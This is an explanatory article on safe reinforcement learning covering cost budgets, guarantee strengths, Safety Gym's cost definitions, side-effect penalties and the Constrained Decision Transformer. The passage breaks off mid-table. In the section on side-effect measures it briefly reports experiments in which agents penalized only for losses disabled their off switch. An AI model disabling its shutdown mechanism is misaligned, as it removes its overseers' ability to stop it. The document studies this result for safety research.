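# Learned cost budgets and formally verified safety guarantees in control policies

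## Costs, budgets and two kinds of safety claim

A control policy is the rule that a robot, vehicle or other automatic system uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Engineers wrote these rules by hand for decades, but many now train a neural network to choose actions through reinforcement learning. The system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. But a reward for fast delivery does not penalize a robot for knocking over a vase along the way. Side effects like this, which are changes to the surroundings that the task did not require, need a separate limit.

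Researchers in safe reinforcement learning study these limits. They can record harm as a cost, set a budget for it, and train the policy until it tends to stay within that budget. This gives a soft learned constraint, supported by evidence from trials. Or they can write a mathematical model of the system and prove that the harm cannot occur in any case the model covers, which gives a formally verified guarantee. Papers describe both kinds of policy as safe, but a policy with only a learned constraint may still exceed its budget in any single run.

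### Reward, cost and budget

Training and testing run in episodes with a maximum length. At time step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$, the policy picks an action $a_t$, and the environment, real or simulated, returns a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$. The cost records something unwanted. In the simplest scheme it is 1 for every step in which the robot touches a forbidden object and 0 otherwise. The full record of an episode is called a trajectory, written $\tau$. The sum of its rewards is the return $R(\tau)$, and the sum of its costs is the total cost $C(\tau)$.

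The usual way to combine the two is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends, perhaps with an element of chance, only on the present state and action. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, look for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return, $\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)]$, among the policies whose expected cost stays within a budget $\kappa$:

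$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[C(\tau)]\le\kappa .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value, the average over all the trajectories the policy could produce, weighted by their likelihood. The policy should earn as much reward as it can on average while keeping its average cost at or below $\kappa$. The budget limits only the costs the designer chose to record, so a policy can break the vase and stay within budget if nobody assigned a cost to breaking it.

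Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing the constraint and attribute the popularity of this one to cost having the same additive form as reward. A training algorithm can therefore combine the two into one score, reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. It raises the multiplier $\lambda$ while the estimated cost exceeds the budget and lowers it when the cost falls below. Because $\lambda$ is tuned to one value of the budget $\kappa$, an operator who later wants a stricter budget has to train again. Liu and colleagues set out to remove that restriction.

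A budget for a whole episode can also be written as a limit on each step. Wachi and colleagues show that, when costs are never negative, an episode stays within its budget exactly when no step costs more than the remaining budget. With a budget of 10 and 7 already used, the next step may cost at most 3. This equivalence applies to each trajectory, whereas the CMDP formula constrains only the average across trajectories.

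### Learning from records

Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on trial and error, which is a problem when errors must be avoided. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses a fixed set of recorded episodes, produced by whatever policies or people were in control, so nobody has to put a half-trained policy in charge of a real machine. In their table of methods and guarantees, Wachi and colleagues list the Constrained Decision Transformer, the method of Liu and colleagues, as safe during training, but only because an offline method does not interact with the environment while it trains. They list no guarantee for it after training.

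The drawback is that the algorithm cannot check its estimates against the environment. This may do little harm for reward, since adding the same error to every estimate does not change which policy ranks highest. Errors in cost estimates matter more because the algorithm compares those estimates with a fixed limit. Liu and colleagues point out that a small underestimate can produce an unsafe policy, while an overestimate can produce one that is more conservative than necessary.

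Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced the Decision Transformer, which avoids much of this estimation by treating control as a sequence-prediction problem. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Here each time step supplies three items, or tokens: a return-to-go, a state and an action. The return-to-go is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. If a three-step episode earns rewards of 2, 0 and 3, its returns-to-go are 5, 3 and 3.

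During training, the network takes a stretch of recorded steps as input and predicts the recorded action at each one. Each prediction can use the state and return-to-go for that step, but no information about later steps except what the return-to-go contains. Training reduces the error between the predicted and recorded actions. This is imitation, but because the input includes how well the episode turned out from that point on, the network can associate different actions in the same state with different results.

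When the trained network is used, the future rewards are not yet known, so the operator sets the first return-to-go to the total reward they want. The network produces an action, the environment returns a reward, and the program subtracts that reward from the target before the next step. A target of 5 becomes 3 once the system has earned 2. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the desired return to a command and the history of states and actions to context. A cost-to-go token applies the same method to harm.

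Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network of nodes in which every step subtracts one point until the walker reaches a goal. They trained the model only on random walks, but it produced shortest paths when they steered it towards the highest achievable returns. On a set of simulated locomotion tasks, scored so that 100 is expert level, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning, then a leading offline method, and 46.4 for plain imitation without the return token. Results elsewhere were uneven, and on the Atari game Qbert it scored 15.4 against 104.2 for Conservative Q-Learning.

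They also ran plain imitation on only the best-scoring part of the data, and on many tasks it did about as well. This supports the view that the return token only selects among kinds of behaviour already in the data. Training does not force the return earned to equal the return requested, and the data contain no examples of returns far outside the recorded range.

### Four claims of rising strength

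Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 80 in the tenth. Its expected cost is 8, so it satisfies a CMDP constraint with a budget of 10, even though its cost in one episode out of ten is eight times the budget. Whether the policy counts as safe depends on which of four claims a paper is making.

| Claim | Statement | The example policy, budget 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured average | Mean cost over the test episodes is at most $\kappa$ | Passes or fails with the sample |
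| Bound on expected cost | Proof that $\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]\le\kappa$ | True: 8 is below 10 |
| Bound on probability | Proof that $\Pr[C(\tau)>\kappa]\le\delta$ | True only if $\delta$ is 10% or more |
| Every trajectory | Proof that $C(\tau)\le\kappa$ for every trajectory of a stated model | False |

The claims are ordered by how much an operator can learn from each about a single run, but a more informative claim does not always imply a less informative one. For example, a policy with a 1% chance of incurring a cost of 5,000 meets a probability bound of 1%, yet its expected cost is 50.

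Benchmarks mostly report the measured average cost. They divide it by the budget and call a policy safe when this normalised cost is below 1. The example policy's true normalised cost is 0.8, but a test can easily miss that. If the episodes are independent, a tester who runs ten has about a 35% chance of seeing no bad episode and reporting a cost of zero. The tester has about a 39% chance of seeing exactly one, which gives the correct average, and about a 26% chance of seeing two or more, which raises the measured average to at least 16 and makes the policy fail.

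A proved bound on expected cost doesn't depend on which episodes were sampled, but it still limits only the average. With a mean cost of 8, nearly 80% of episodes can exceed a budget of 10, provided that each exceeds it only slightly and the rest have zero cost. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) therefore places limits on expected total cost in the weakest of its three levels of safety, where a method only encourages the system to respect the constraint. The middle level requires the constraint to hold with a stated probability, and the top level requires it to hold at all times.

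A probability bound limits the chance of failure in a single episode. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) requires the system to stay in a set of safe states for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. It also shows how to meet this requirement with a budget. The chance of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a policy that keeps the expected number at or below $\delta$ also keeps the chance at or below $\delta$. The budget must be very small, however. To hold the chance of failure to 5% in this way, a policy may average no more than one unsafe step in twenty episodes.

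A policy can meet a limit on the probability of violation without meeting the cost budget derived from that limit. If the cost in the example counts unsafe steps, the policy exactly meets a 10% probability limit, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 8, which exceeds the derived budget of 0.1. So a cost limit can ensure that a probability limit is met, but the two problems are not equivalent, and an algorithm that solves one may reject good solutions to the other.

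Proving a claim about every trajectory requires a model of how the system moves. Brunke and colleagues write it as $x_{k+1}=f_k(x_k,u_k,w_k)$, where the next state depends on the present state $x_k$, the controller's command $u_k$ and a disturbance $w_k$, such as a gust of wind. A policy and the system it controls form a closed loop, and a proof of safety over time has to cover this loop. A network can respond reasonably to each input and still steer the system into a bad state over fifty steps, because each action changes the next input.

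Such proofs rely mainly on reachable sets and forward-invariant sets. The reachable set after $k$ steps contains every state the closed loop could be in at that point, given the starting states and disturbances the model allows. If no reachable set up to step $N$ contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe for $N$ steps. A forward-invariant set is a set of states that the loop never leaves once inside. For a car behind a stationary obstacle, a candidate is the set of combinations of speed and distance from which the brakes can still stop the car in time. If the controller always brakes at the edge of this set, and the brakes perform as the model assumes, the car remains in the set for as long as it drives. A proof that uses a forward-invariant set is therefore not limited to $N$ steps, but finding such a set for a complicated system can be hard.

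All of this holds for the model. Brunke and colleagues state that guarantees derive only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. If a wet road makes stopping distances longer than those in the model, the proof is still mathematically valid but no longer describes the car.

Some methods set out to give the strongest guarantee but achieve it only in an idealised form. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) requires every trajectory to stay within the budget, "with probability one in theory". Its theorem describes an ideal distribution that gives zero probability to trajectories over budget. This distribution exists if at least a share $e^{-\epsilon}$ of the recorded behaviour stays within budget, where $\epsilon$ limits how far the new behaviour may depart from the old. With $\epsilon=2$ the share is about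 14%. The working system, however, plans with a generative model fitted to the data, which only approximates the ideal distribution. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimated reward and cost, which is a weaker guarantee than staying within budget with probability one.

### Three senses of "hard constraint"

The word "hard" causes the most confusion here because it can refer to the aim of training, a mechanism inside the controller, or a theorem.

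Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, call a constraint soft if it caps expected cost at some threshold, and hard if it demands zero violation in every state. They use "hard" to describe the aim of their method. For each state, the method uses recorded data to estimate the worst future violation under the best available policy. Where the estimate is zero or less, training maximizes reward among the actions estimated to be safe. Elsewhere it minimizes the violation. The objective is strict, but the boundary between the two regions is a learned estimate and can be wrong. Zheng and colleagues write that only their method can "guarantee safety satisfaction in all tasks", but they base this claim on average results measured on benchmarks.

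*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) uses "hard constraint" to mean one that the network satisfies by construction. It adds a final layer that moves any forbidden output to an allowed one. In one example, the network must return two numbers, the first at least as large as the second. The raw output is (3, 5), and the layer replaces it with the nearest allowed pair, (4, 4). The layer enforces the constraints for every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data, as long as an allowed output exists and the constraints meet a technical condition of independence. Penalizing violations during training does not guarantee this. *Pinet* (2025) describes another layer that projects outputs onto the allowed set.

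The layer enforces a rule on one output at a time. For example, a cap on a drone's commanded speed holds at every step but does not prevent a collision with an obstacle flying towards it. To protect the whole trajectory, the designer has to choose a rule for single actions that keeps the closed loop inside a forward-invariant set, and prove that it does. The same requirement applies to safety filters, which check each proposed action and replace it if necessary. Other researchers leave the network unchanged and verify its outputs after training, as with collision-avoidance networks for aircraft.

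The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses "hard guarantees" to mean the proof itself, as distinct from soft constraints and probabilistic guarantees. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) likewise puts strict forward invariance at the hard end of its scale. According to the review, methods at that end need accurate models and accept a conservative controller, which gives up some performance to stay clear of the limit. It recommends combining the approaches, with soft penalties during training and a hard filter in operation.

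The meaning of "hard constraint" varies between papers. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "hard" for constraints that a method actively enforces during training. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) uses it for a limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe region, which other surveys would classify as a probabilistic guarantee.

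### Four questions for any safety claim

A safety claim's label is less useful than the answers to four questions: what is claimed, which situations the claim covers, what it assumes, and what, if anything, was measured. The work of Mestres and colleagues on a walking robot and a small drone is a good first case because it includes both theorems and trials.

Their theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the constraint value of each successive policy during training stays below a small margin if the first policy was safe, and shrinks towards that margin if it was not. The constraint value is an average over trajectories, so the theorem bounds expected cost, unless the designer chooses a constraint that encodes a probability. It covers episodes of fixed length, with starting states drawn from a fixed distribution and an environment that behaves as it did in training.

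The assumptions include a smooth constraint, small enough training steps and a minimum number of trial episodes before each update. That minimum grows with the size of the network. It is roughly 400 million episodes for a network of 100,000 parameters, with gradient estimates bounded by 1, an error tolerance of 0.1 and a 0.1% chance of failure per update. The chances of failure add up, so after 100 updates the theorem guarantees the result with a probability of only 90%.

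Mestres and colleagues trained each simulated task with five random seeds and counted the share of episodes with at least one violation. Their method had far fewer than a standard algorithm without a constraint. A standard algorithm with a penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well on a squatting task, but only with a suitable penalty weight, which they could not know in advance. They then ran the policies on a real humanoid robot and a real drone, which avoided approaching obstacles. They report that the experiments did not meet the theorem's requirements for the number of episodes or the step size, and that its guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed. The theorem gives a reason to expect the method to work, but the evidence that these policies are safe comes from the violation rate in simulation and a limited set of hardware trials.

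## Safety Gym: turning side effects into a cost

Setting a cost budget requires first deciding which events count as a cost. Much of the research on budgets uses the definitions in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed it to return reward and cost as separate signals. They argue that a designer who instead subtracts a penalty from the reward cannot know before training how large the penalty should be to match the safety requirement. The robot learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large.

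### Robots, tasks and obstacles

Safety Gym has three robots. Point turns and moves on a flat plane, Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each can attempt three tasks: reaching a series of goal positions (Goal), pressing whichever button is highlighted (Button), or pushing a box to a goal (Push). Level 0 of each task has no unsafe objects, level 1 has some, and level 2 has many. Each episode starts with a new random layout, so a robot cannot succeed by memorizing a route.

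| Object | Description | What can produce a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the ground with no physical substance | Entering it |
| Vase | A small movable block that stands for something fragile | Touching or moving it |
| Pillar | A large fixed obstacle | Touching it |
| Wrong button | Any button other than the highlighted one | Pressing it |
| Gremlin | An object that moves around by itself | Touching it |

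By default, Safety Gym uses a cost of 0 or 1 per time step. The simulator reports a cost for each kind of object and an aggregate cost. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues used an aggregate that never exceeds 1, so a robot that touches a vase while standing in a hazard adds 1 to its total, not 2. They set a budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode, which allows unsafe contact in 2.5% of steps on average, but Safety Gym lets the system's designer choose the budget.

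Staying within the cost limit conflicts with performing well on the tasks. Ray and colleagues compared PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a version that adjusts a multiplier on cost during training. Across the 18 tasks at levels 1 and 2, the constrained version exceeded the limit by only 2.6% as much as ordinary PPO, but its return was 24% of ordinary PPO's. With the Doggo robot, it earned almost no return.

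Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt the suite on newer physics software and added robots and tasks. In the new velocity tasks, a robot earns reward for running fast and incurs a cost of 1 at every step above a speed limit, according to the *Safe Velocity* page. Ji and colleagues kept the budget of 25. A four-legged "ant" trained with ordinary PPO had an average cost of about 958 per episode, 38 times the budget. With a multiplier on cost, the average fell to 22% of the budget and the ant kept 54% of the reward.

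### The vase that does not count

Goal level 1 contains eight hazards and one vase, and Ray and colleagues state that the vase has no cost. Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, keeps this rule, and the code in its *Task Example* adds the vase with `is_constrained=False`. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases, and the setting changes to `True`, so the vases do have a cost.

At level 1, the robot can detect the vase, but hitting it adds nothing to the cost. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page lists 16 distance readings for vases among the robot's observations at both levels. Suppose one policy hits the vase in every episode and another never does. If both spend an average of ten steps in hazards, both have a cost of 10 and a normalised cost of 0.4, so both count as safe in a benchmark.

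Even at level 2, the default cost measures a collision with a vase more than the lasting change it causes. Safety-Gymnasium's *FreeGeom* page describes costs for touching a vase, for making it move faster than a threshold, and for displacing it, but the displacement cost is off by default. If a robot shoves a vase aside and drives on, the cost stops once the vase slows down, although the vase is still out of place. With the displacement cost on, a vase shoved far enough at step 200 would add to the total at each of the remaining 800 steps.

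Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that it only moves the problem from the reward function to the cost function, which a designer can get wrong just as easily. Ray and colleagues reply that researchers can learn costs from human data, as they do rewards. They also expect a learned rule such as "do not strike a human" to carry over to new tasks better than a learned reward does. In *TraCeS*, Low and Kumar (2025) learn the cost because writing one by hand means anticipating every unsafe behaviour. Their method uses sparse safety labels to estimate how much each step contributed to the outcome. Designers then don't need a complete list of harms, but the labels still have to reflect the harms that matter.

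### What a sum leaves out

With a cost of 0 or 1 per step, ten light touches and ten steps of serious damage both total 10 and fit a budget of 10. Ten one-step entries into hazards also cost the same as one ten-step stay. Some formulas retain more information. The one on Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom* page increases a hazard's cost as the robot approaches the centre of the circle. Converting that cost to 0 or 1 removes the difference between the edge and the centre.

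One remedy is to weight the costs by severity. Another is to give each kind of harm its own budget, which the CMDP allows by replacing the single constraint with several:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[C_i(\tau)]\le\kappa_i\quad\text{for each kind of cost } i .$$

The table compares these choices for a robot that behaves the same way in every episode.

| Behaviour per episode | One budget of 10, equal costs | One budget of 10, damage weighted 5 | Budgets of 10 for touches and 0.1 for damage |
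|---|---|---|---|
| Ten light touches | 10: within | 10: within | Within both |
| Two steps of damage | 2: within | 10: within | Over the damage budget |
| Ten steps of damage | 10: within | 50: over | Over the damage budget |

The weight sets how much a step of damage counts relative to a light touch. At a weight of 5, a robot that avoids all light touches can cause two steps of damage and stay within the budget. At a weight of 11, a single step of damage exceeds the whole budget, but some damage is still allowed because the constraint applies to the average over episodes. A policy that causes one step of damage in nine episodes out of ten, and touches nothing else, has an expected cost of 9.9, which is within the budget.

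Separate budgets prevent this exchange. If damage costs 1 per step and its budget is 0.1, no more than one episode in ten can include any damage, however few light touches there are. But the training algorithm then has to balance several limits at once, with a separate multiplier for each. Safety Gym already reports costs by kind of object, but a separate budget for vases would still count a light touch and a breakage the same. Either remedy therefore requires the designer to record severity first.

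### Measuring side effects without a list

All these costs are based on a list of objects and events. Two more general measures instead compare the state a system has reached with a baseline state and score how many possibilities the system has closed off or changed.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, first define $R(x;y)$, the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. In the simplest case it is 1 if the system can get from $x$ to $y$ and 0 if it cannot. A discounted version also gives lower values to states that take longer to reach. Relative reachability compares the current state $x$ with a baseline state $b$. For each of the $N$ possible states $y$, it takes the reachability lost by being in $x$ instead of $b$, counts any gain as zero, and averages the results:

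$$D(x,b)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{y}\max\{0,\;R(b;y)-R(x;y)\}.$$

A room with two positions for the robot and two vases, each intact or broken, has eight possible states. If the robot breaks one vase and nobody can mend it, four states become unreachable and the relative reachability penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, six become unreachable and the penalty is 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the robot can restore the original state, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so a robot that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other. Under relative reachability, however, each further broken vase adds less to the penalty. In a room with a hundred vases, the penalty for breaking them all is just under 1, less than twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps using human feedback.

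The choice of baseline affects what the system learns to do. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in small grid worlds:

- The **starting state** penalizes every irreversible change since the episode began, whoever caused it. In a sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt, the agent took a dish off the belt to stop a customer from eating it.
- The **inaction baseline** is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing all episode. An agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, then put it back to break, because the vase would have broken without it.
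- The **stepwise inaction baseline** is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at its latest step only. The agent showed neither behaviour. To catch delayed harm, such as placing a vase on the belt, the method also projects both states forward with no further action.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces reachable states with achievable rewards. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its real one. For auxiliary reward $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and pursued that reward from then on. The baseline is $a_0$, the action of doing nothing, and a common form of the penalty is

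$$\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)} ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, and the agent could collect 10 of either after doing nothing. If pushing a box into a corner cuts one of them to 6, the fraction is $4/20$ and the penalty is $0.2\lambda$. The auxiliary rewards need not describe anything people value. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports conservative and effective behaviour even with randomly generated ones.

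AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. In one grid world, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents penalized only for losses disabled their off switch under the inaction baseline, while agents penalized for any change mostly did not. But a penalty on every change also discourages useful ones.

### From penalty to budget

Both measures were designed as penalties to subtract from the reward, but either could serve as the cost. The designer would record the measure's score at each step as the cost $c_t$ and set a budget for the total over the episode. The stepwise baseline works well with this total because it penalizes each action only once. If the baseline were the starting state, a broken vase would add 0.5 at every step until the episode ended, so the total would depend mostly on how early the vase broke.

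The budget would also be harder to interpret than a limit on the number of touches. In the two-vase room, a limit of 0.25 on expected cost would let the robot break one vase in half of its episodes. Some tasks require irreversible effects. Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty over a strict constraint because an agent forbidden to do anything irreversible could never break eggs for an omelette. A budget could allow for the broken eggs, but a robot that found a way to use fewer eggs could then break a vase and stay within the budget.

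Computing relative reachability exactly also requires comparing all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable beyond grid worlds. Recorded episodes show what followed each action but not what would have followed inaction, so labelling them would require a simulator or a learned model. Doing nothing can also cause harm. If a driverless car on a winding road would crash without steering, the baseline already includes the crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty.

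No published budget-conditioned sequence model appears to use either measure as its cost. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review earlier sequence models that take a cost target and mention none that uses either measure. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP to other scoring functions and adjusts $\lambda$ during operation. Its guarantee concerns the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, so the operator sets a limit on those outcomes rather than a budget for the impact measure.

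Anyone who trained such a model would need a separate test of whether it avoids harms in general. SafeLife, a grid-based benchmark, has a side-effect score meant only for evaluation. Weights & Biases, which hosts a description of the benchmark, advises against giving agents this score during training. The vase in Goal level 1, which doesn't count toward the cost, could serve the same purpose if researchers recorded how often the robot hits it.

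### DSRL: recorded episodes with costs

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym for learning by trial and error. Offline methods learn from recorded episodes instead, and the usual collections of these, such as D4RL, had no safety constraints. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2023) filled this gap with DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which contains 38 datasets, one per task, from three simulators.

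Safety-Gymnasium supplies 21 of the collection's 38 tasks. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) lists four tasks at two levels for both Point and Car, plus five velocity tasks. The other 17 come from BulletSafetyGym, where balls, cars, drones and ants complete shorter episodes, and MetaDrive, a driving simulator with traffic. The collection includes the Goal level 1 tasks for both Point and Car. Under Safety-Gymnasium's default costs, hitting the vase adds nothing to a recorded episode's cost, so a network trained on those costs cannot learn from them to avoid the vase.

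Each task has three budgets, which *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives as 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two simulators, with three random seeds for each budget. A method that trains for one fixed budget therefore needs nine policies per task, or 342 for the whole benchmark, while one that takes the budget as an input needs three per task, or 114.

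The average normalised cost across the three budgets can also be misleading. Suppose a policy always incurs a cost of 30, whatever the requested budget. Its normalised costs against budgets of 20, 40 and 80 are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. These average 0.875, so a paper that reports only the average would list the policy as safe, even though it exceeds the strictest budget by 50% and does not adapt to the budget.

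## Constrained Decision Transformer: giving a policy its budget as an input

Liu and colleagues presented the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. They designed it so that a policy's cost would follow the requested budget. An operator trains one network and can then set a limit of 10 units of cost for one episode and 40 for the next. CDT extends the Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from the reward still to come, by adding the cost still to come as an input.

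Liu and colleagues describe CDT as the first successful offline method to adapt to new budgets after training without solving a constrained optimization problem. *SaFormer* (2023), posted a month earlier, also conditions a Decision Transformer on cost tokens, but it generates several candidate actions, uses a second network to predict the long-term cost of each, and discards those that look unsafe. CDT has no second network and sends its output straight to the robot, so its safety depends on how training has taught it to use the budget.

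### From four sequences to an action

At step $t$, the network receives four sequences covering the most recent $K$ steps:

- the returns-to-go, $R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$, where $T$ is the last step of the episode
- the costs-to-go, $C_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} c_{t'}$
- the states
- the actions, up to the previous step

If a five-step episode has costs of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, its costs-to-go are 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues set $K$ to 10, although the episodes last between 100 and 300 steps. A collision that happened 50 steps ago is therefore no longer in the network's input, except as a reduction in the remaining budget.

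An action for a robot is a list of numbers, such as the forces for its motors. The original Decision Transformer outputs one value for each number. CDT instead outputs a normal, or Gaussian, distribution, and the program draws the action from it:

$$\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o_t)=\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(o_t),\,\Sigma_\theta(o_t)\big).$$

Here $o_t$ stands for the four input sequences, $\theta$ for the network's weights, $\mu$ for the centre of the distribution and $\Sigma$ for its spread. Training adjusts the weights to minimize

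$$\mathbb{E}_{o,a}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a\mid o)\;-\;\eta\,H[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)]\big],$$

where $a$ is the recorded action. The first term is the negative log-likelihood, which falls as the network assigns a higher probability density to the recorded action. The second contains the entropy $H$, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, and the weight $\eta$ sets how strongly training favours a wide spread.

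Suppose an action is a single number, the recorded value is 0.5, and the network's distribution has mean 0.3 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The error is 0.2, so the first term is $\ln\sigma + 0.2^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant. This is lowest at $\sigma=0.2$, where the standard deviation equals the error. The loss is higher if the network is overconfident ($\sigma=0.1$) or too uncertain ($\sigma=0.4$). Adding the entropy term with $\eta=0.1$ raises the best $\sigma$ only slightly, from 0.20 to 0.21, so at that weight it is a mild correction against overconfidence.

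A Gaussian has only one peak, so it can fit poorly when the recorded actions fall into two groups. If half the recorded episodes pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, with the same cost and return, the best-fitting centre is an action between the two, which steers toward the obstacle. The network can separate the groups only if something else in its inputs, such as the last few actions, differs between them.

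The loss does not penalize cost. The network is trained to predict the recorded actions in an episode with a cost of 80 just as it is in one with a cost of 0. The budget therefore affects behaviour only as much as the recorded actions vary with the cost-to-go. Bai and colleagues later addressed this weakness with an explicit cost penalty.

Liu and colleagues argue that drawing actions at random makes the policy safer when the network misjudges an action missing from the data. In their example, three actions earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The third has a cost of 10 and the others have none. The data contain only the first two, and the policy correctly rates the third as the most rewarding but wrongly rates it as safe. A deterministic policy always chooses the third action, for an expected cost of 10, while a random policy that chooses in proportion to reward takes it half the time, for an expected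 cost of 5.

The result of this example depends on which action is costly. If it were the first action, the deterministic policy would incur no cost, while the random policy would choose that action one time in six and have an expected cost of about 1.7. Liu and colleagues offer their explanation as a conjecture, and their experiments provide better support for random actions.

### Counting down during an episode

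When the robot is running, CDT counts down its cost target in the same way that the Decision Transformer counts down its return target. The operator supplies a target return $R_1$ and sets the first cost-to-go $C_1$ to the budget, and after each step the program updates both:

$$R_{t+1}=R_t-r_t,\qquad C_{t+1}=C_t-c_t .$$

*CORMA* (2026), a later paper on handling several constraints, describes CDT as using the same rule. The table shows one possible episode with a target return of 80 and a budget of 10.

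| Reward so far | Cost so far | Return-to-go input | Cost-to-go input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 10 |
| 20 | 3 | 60 | 7 |
| 55 | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| 60 | 12 | 20 | −2 |

When the remaining budget is 7, the network tends to reproduce recorded actions that led to 7 more units of cost, and when it is 0, the network tends to act as the robot did in stretches of episodes where no further cost occurred. The policy can therefore become more careful as it uses up its budget, even without a penalty for cost.

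A cost-to-go of −2, by contrast, never appears in the original records, because recorded costs are never negative and so neither are their sums. The network still produces an action, but it has to extrapolate, and it may or may not behave much as it would at 0. Meanwhile, the return-to-go target is still 20 more units of reward.

The evaluation procedure that Liu and colleagues publish lets the cost-to-go fall below zero and still runs to the end of the episode. The negative value is only an input to the network, and no part of the procedure blocks an action or stops the robot. An operator who wants the robot to stop when its budget runs out has to add that rule separately.

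Liu and colleagues list the countdown's need for an immediate and correct cost signal among the method's limitations. A simulator supplies this signal at every step. On a real machine, a sensor must detect each costly event, and if it misses three, the network acts as though it had three more units left in its budget than it does. Even with a perfect signal, subtraction applies the budget to the current episode, whereas a CMDP limits the average cost across episodes. The two can differ when costs depend on chance.

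### Requests that no recorded episode can match

Operators can give an ordinary Decision Transformer a very high target return, even one it may not reach. This becomes risky when the network also has a cost target, because the return may be unachievable at that cost. The network must then miss at least one target, and nothing in its inputs gives cost priority over return.

Liu and colleagues describe the conflict with two functions of the dataset. The reward frontier, $\mathrm{RF}(\kappa)$, is the highest return among recorded episodes that cost exactly $\kappa$. The Pareto frontier, $\mathrm{PF}(\kappa)$, is the highest return among those that cost $\kappa$ or less. Suppose the data contain only four episodes:

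| Episode | Total cost | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 |
| B | 6 | 70 |
| C | 10 | 60 |
| D | 25 | 90 |

At a budget of 10, the reward frontier is 60, from episode C, and the Pareto frontier is 70, from episode B. No episode achieved a return of 85 at a cost of 10. If an operator requests that combination, a network trained on these records could imitate episode D, which has the closest return, or episode C, which matches the cost.

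The repair is to add training examples in which somebody makes the impossible request and the robot responds with the best safe behaviour on record. For a requested return $\rho$ and budget $\kappa$, the program finds the highest-return episode $\tau^*$ with a cost of at most $\kappa$. It copies the episode, leaves the states and actions unchanged, and shifts both sequences of targets:

$$R'_t=R^*_t+\rho-R(\tau^*),\qquad C'_t=C^*_t+\kappa-C(\tau^*).$$

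For the request of 85 at a cost of 10, the program chooses episode B. It adds $85-70=15$ to every return-to-go and $10-6=4$ to every cost-to-go. If B had 30 units of reward and 2 of cost still to come at its midpoint, the copy has these values:

| Point in episode B | Return-to-go | After relabelling | Cost-to-go | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 85 | 6 | 10 |
| Midpoint | 30 | 45 | 2 | 6 |

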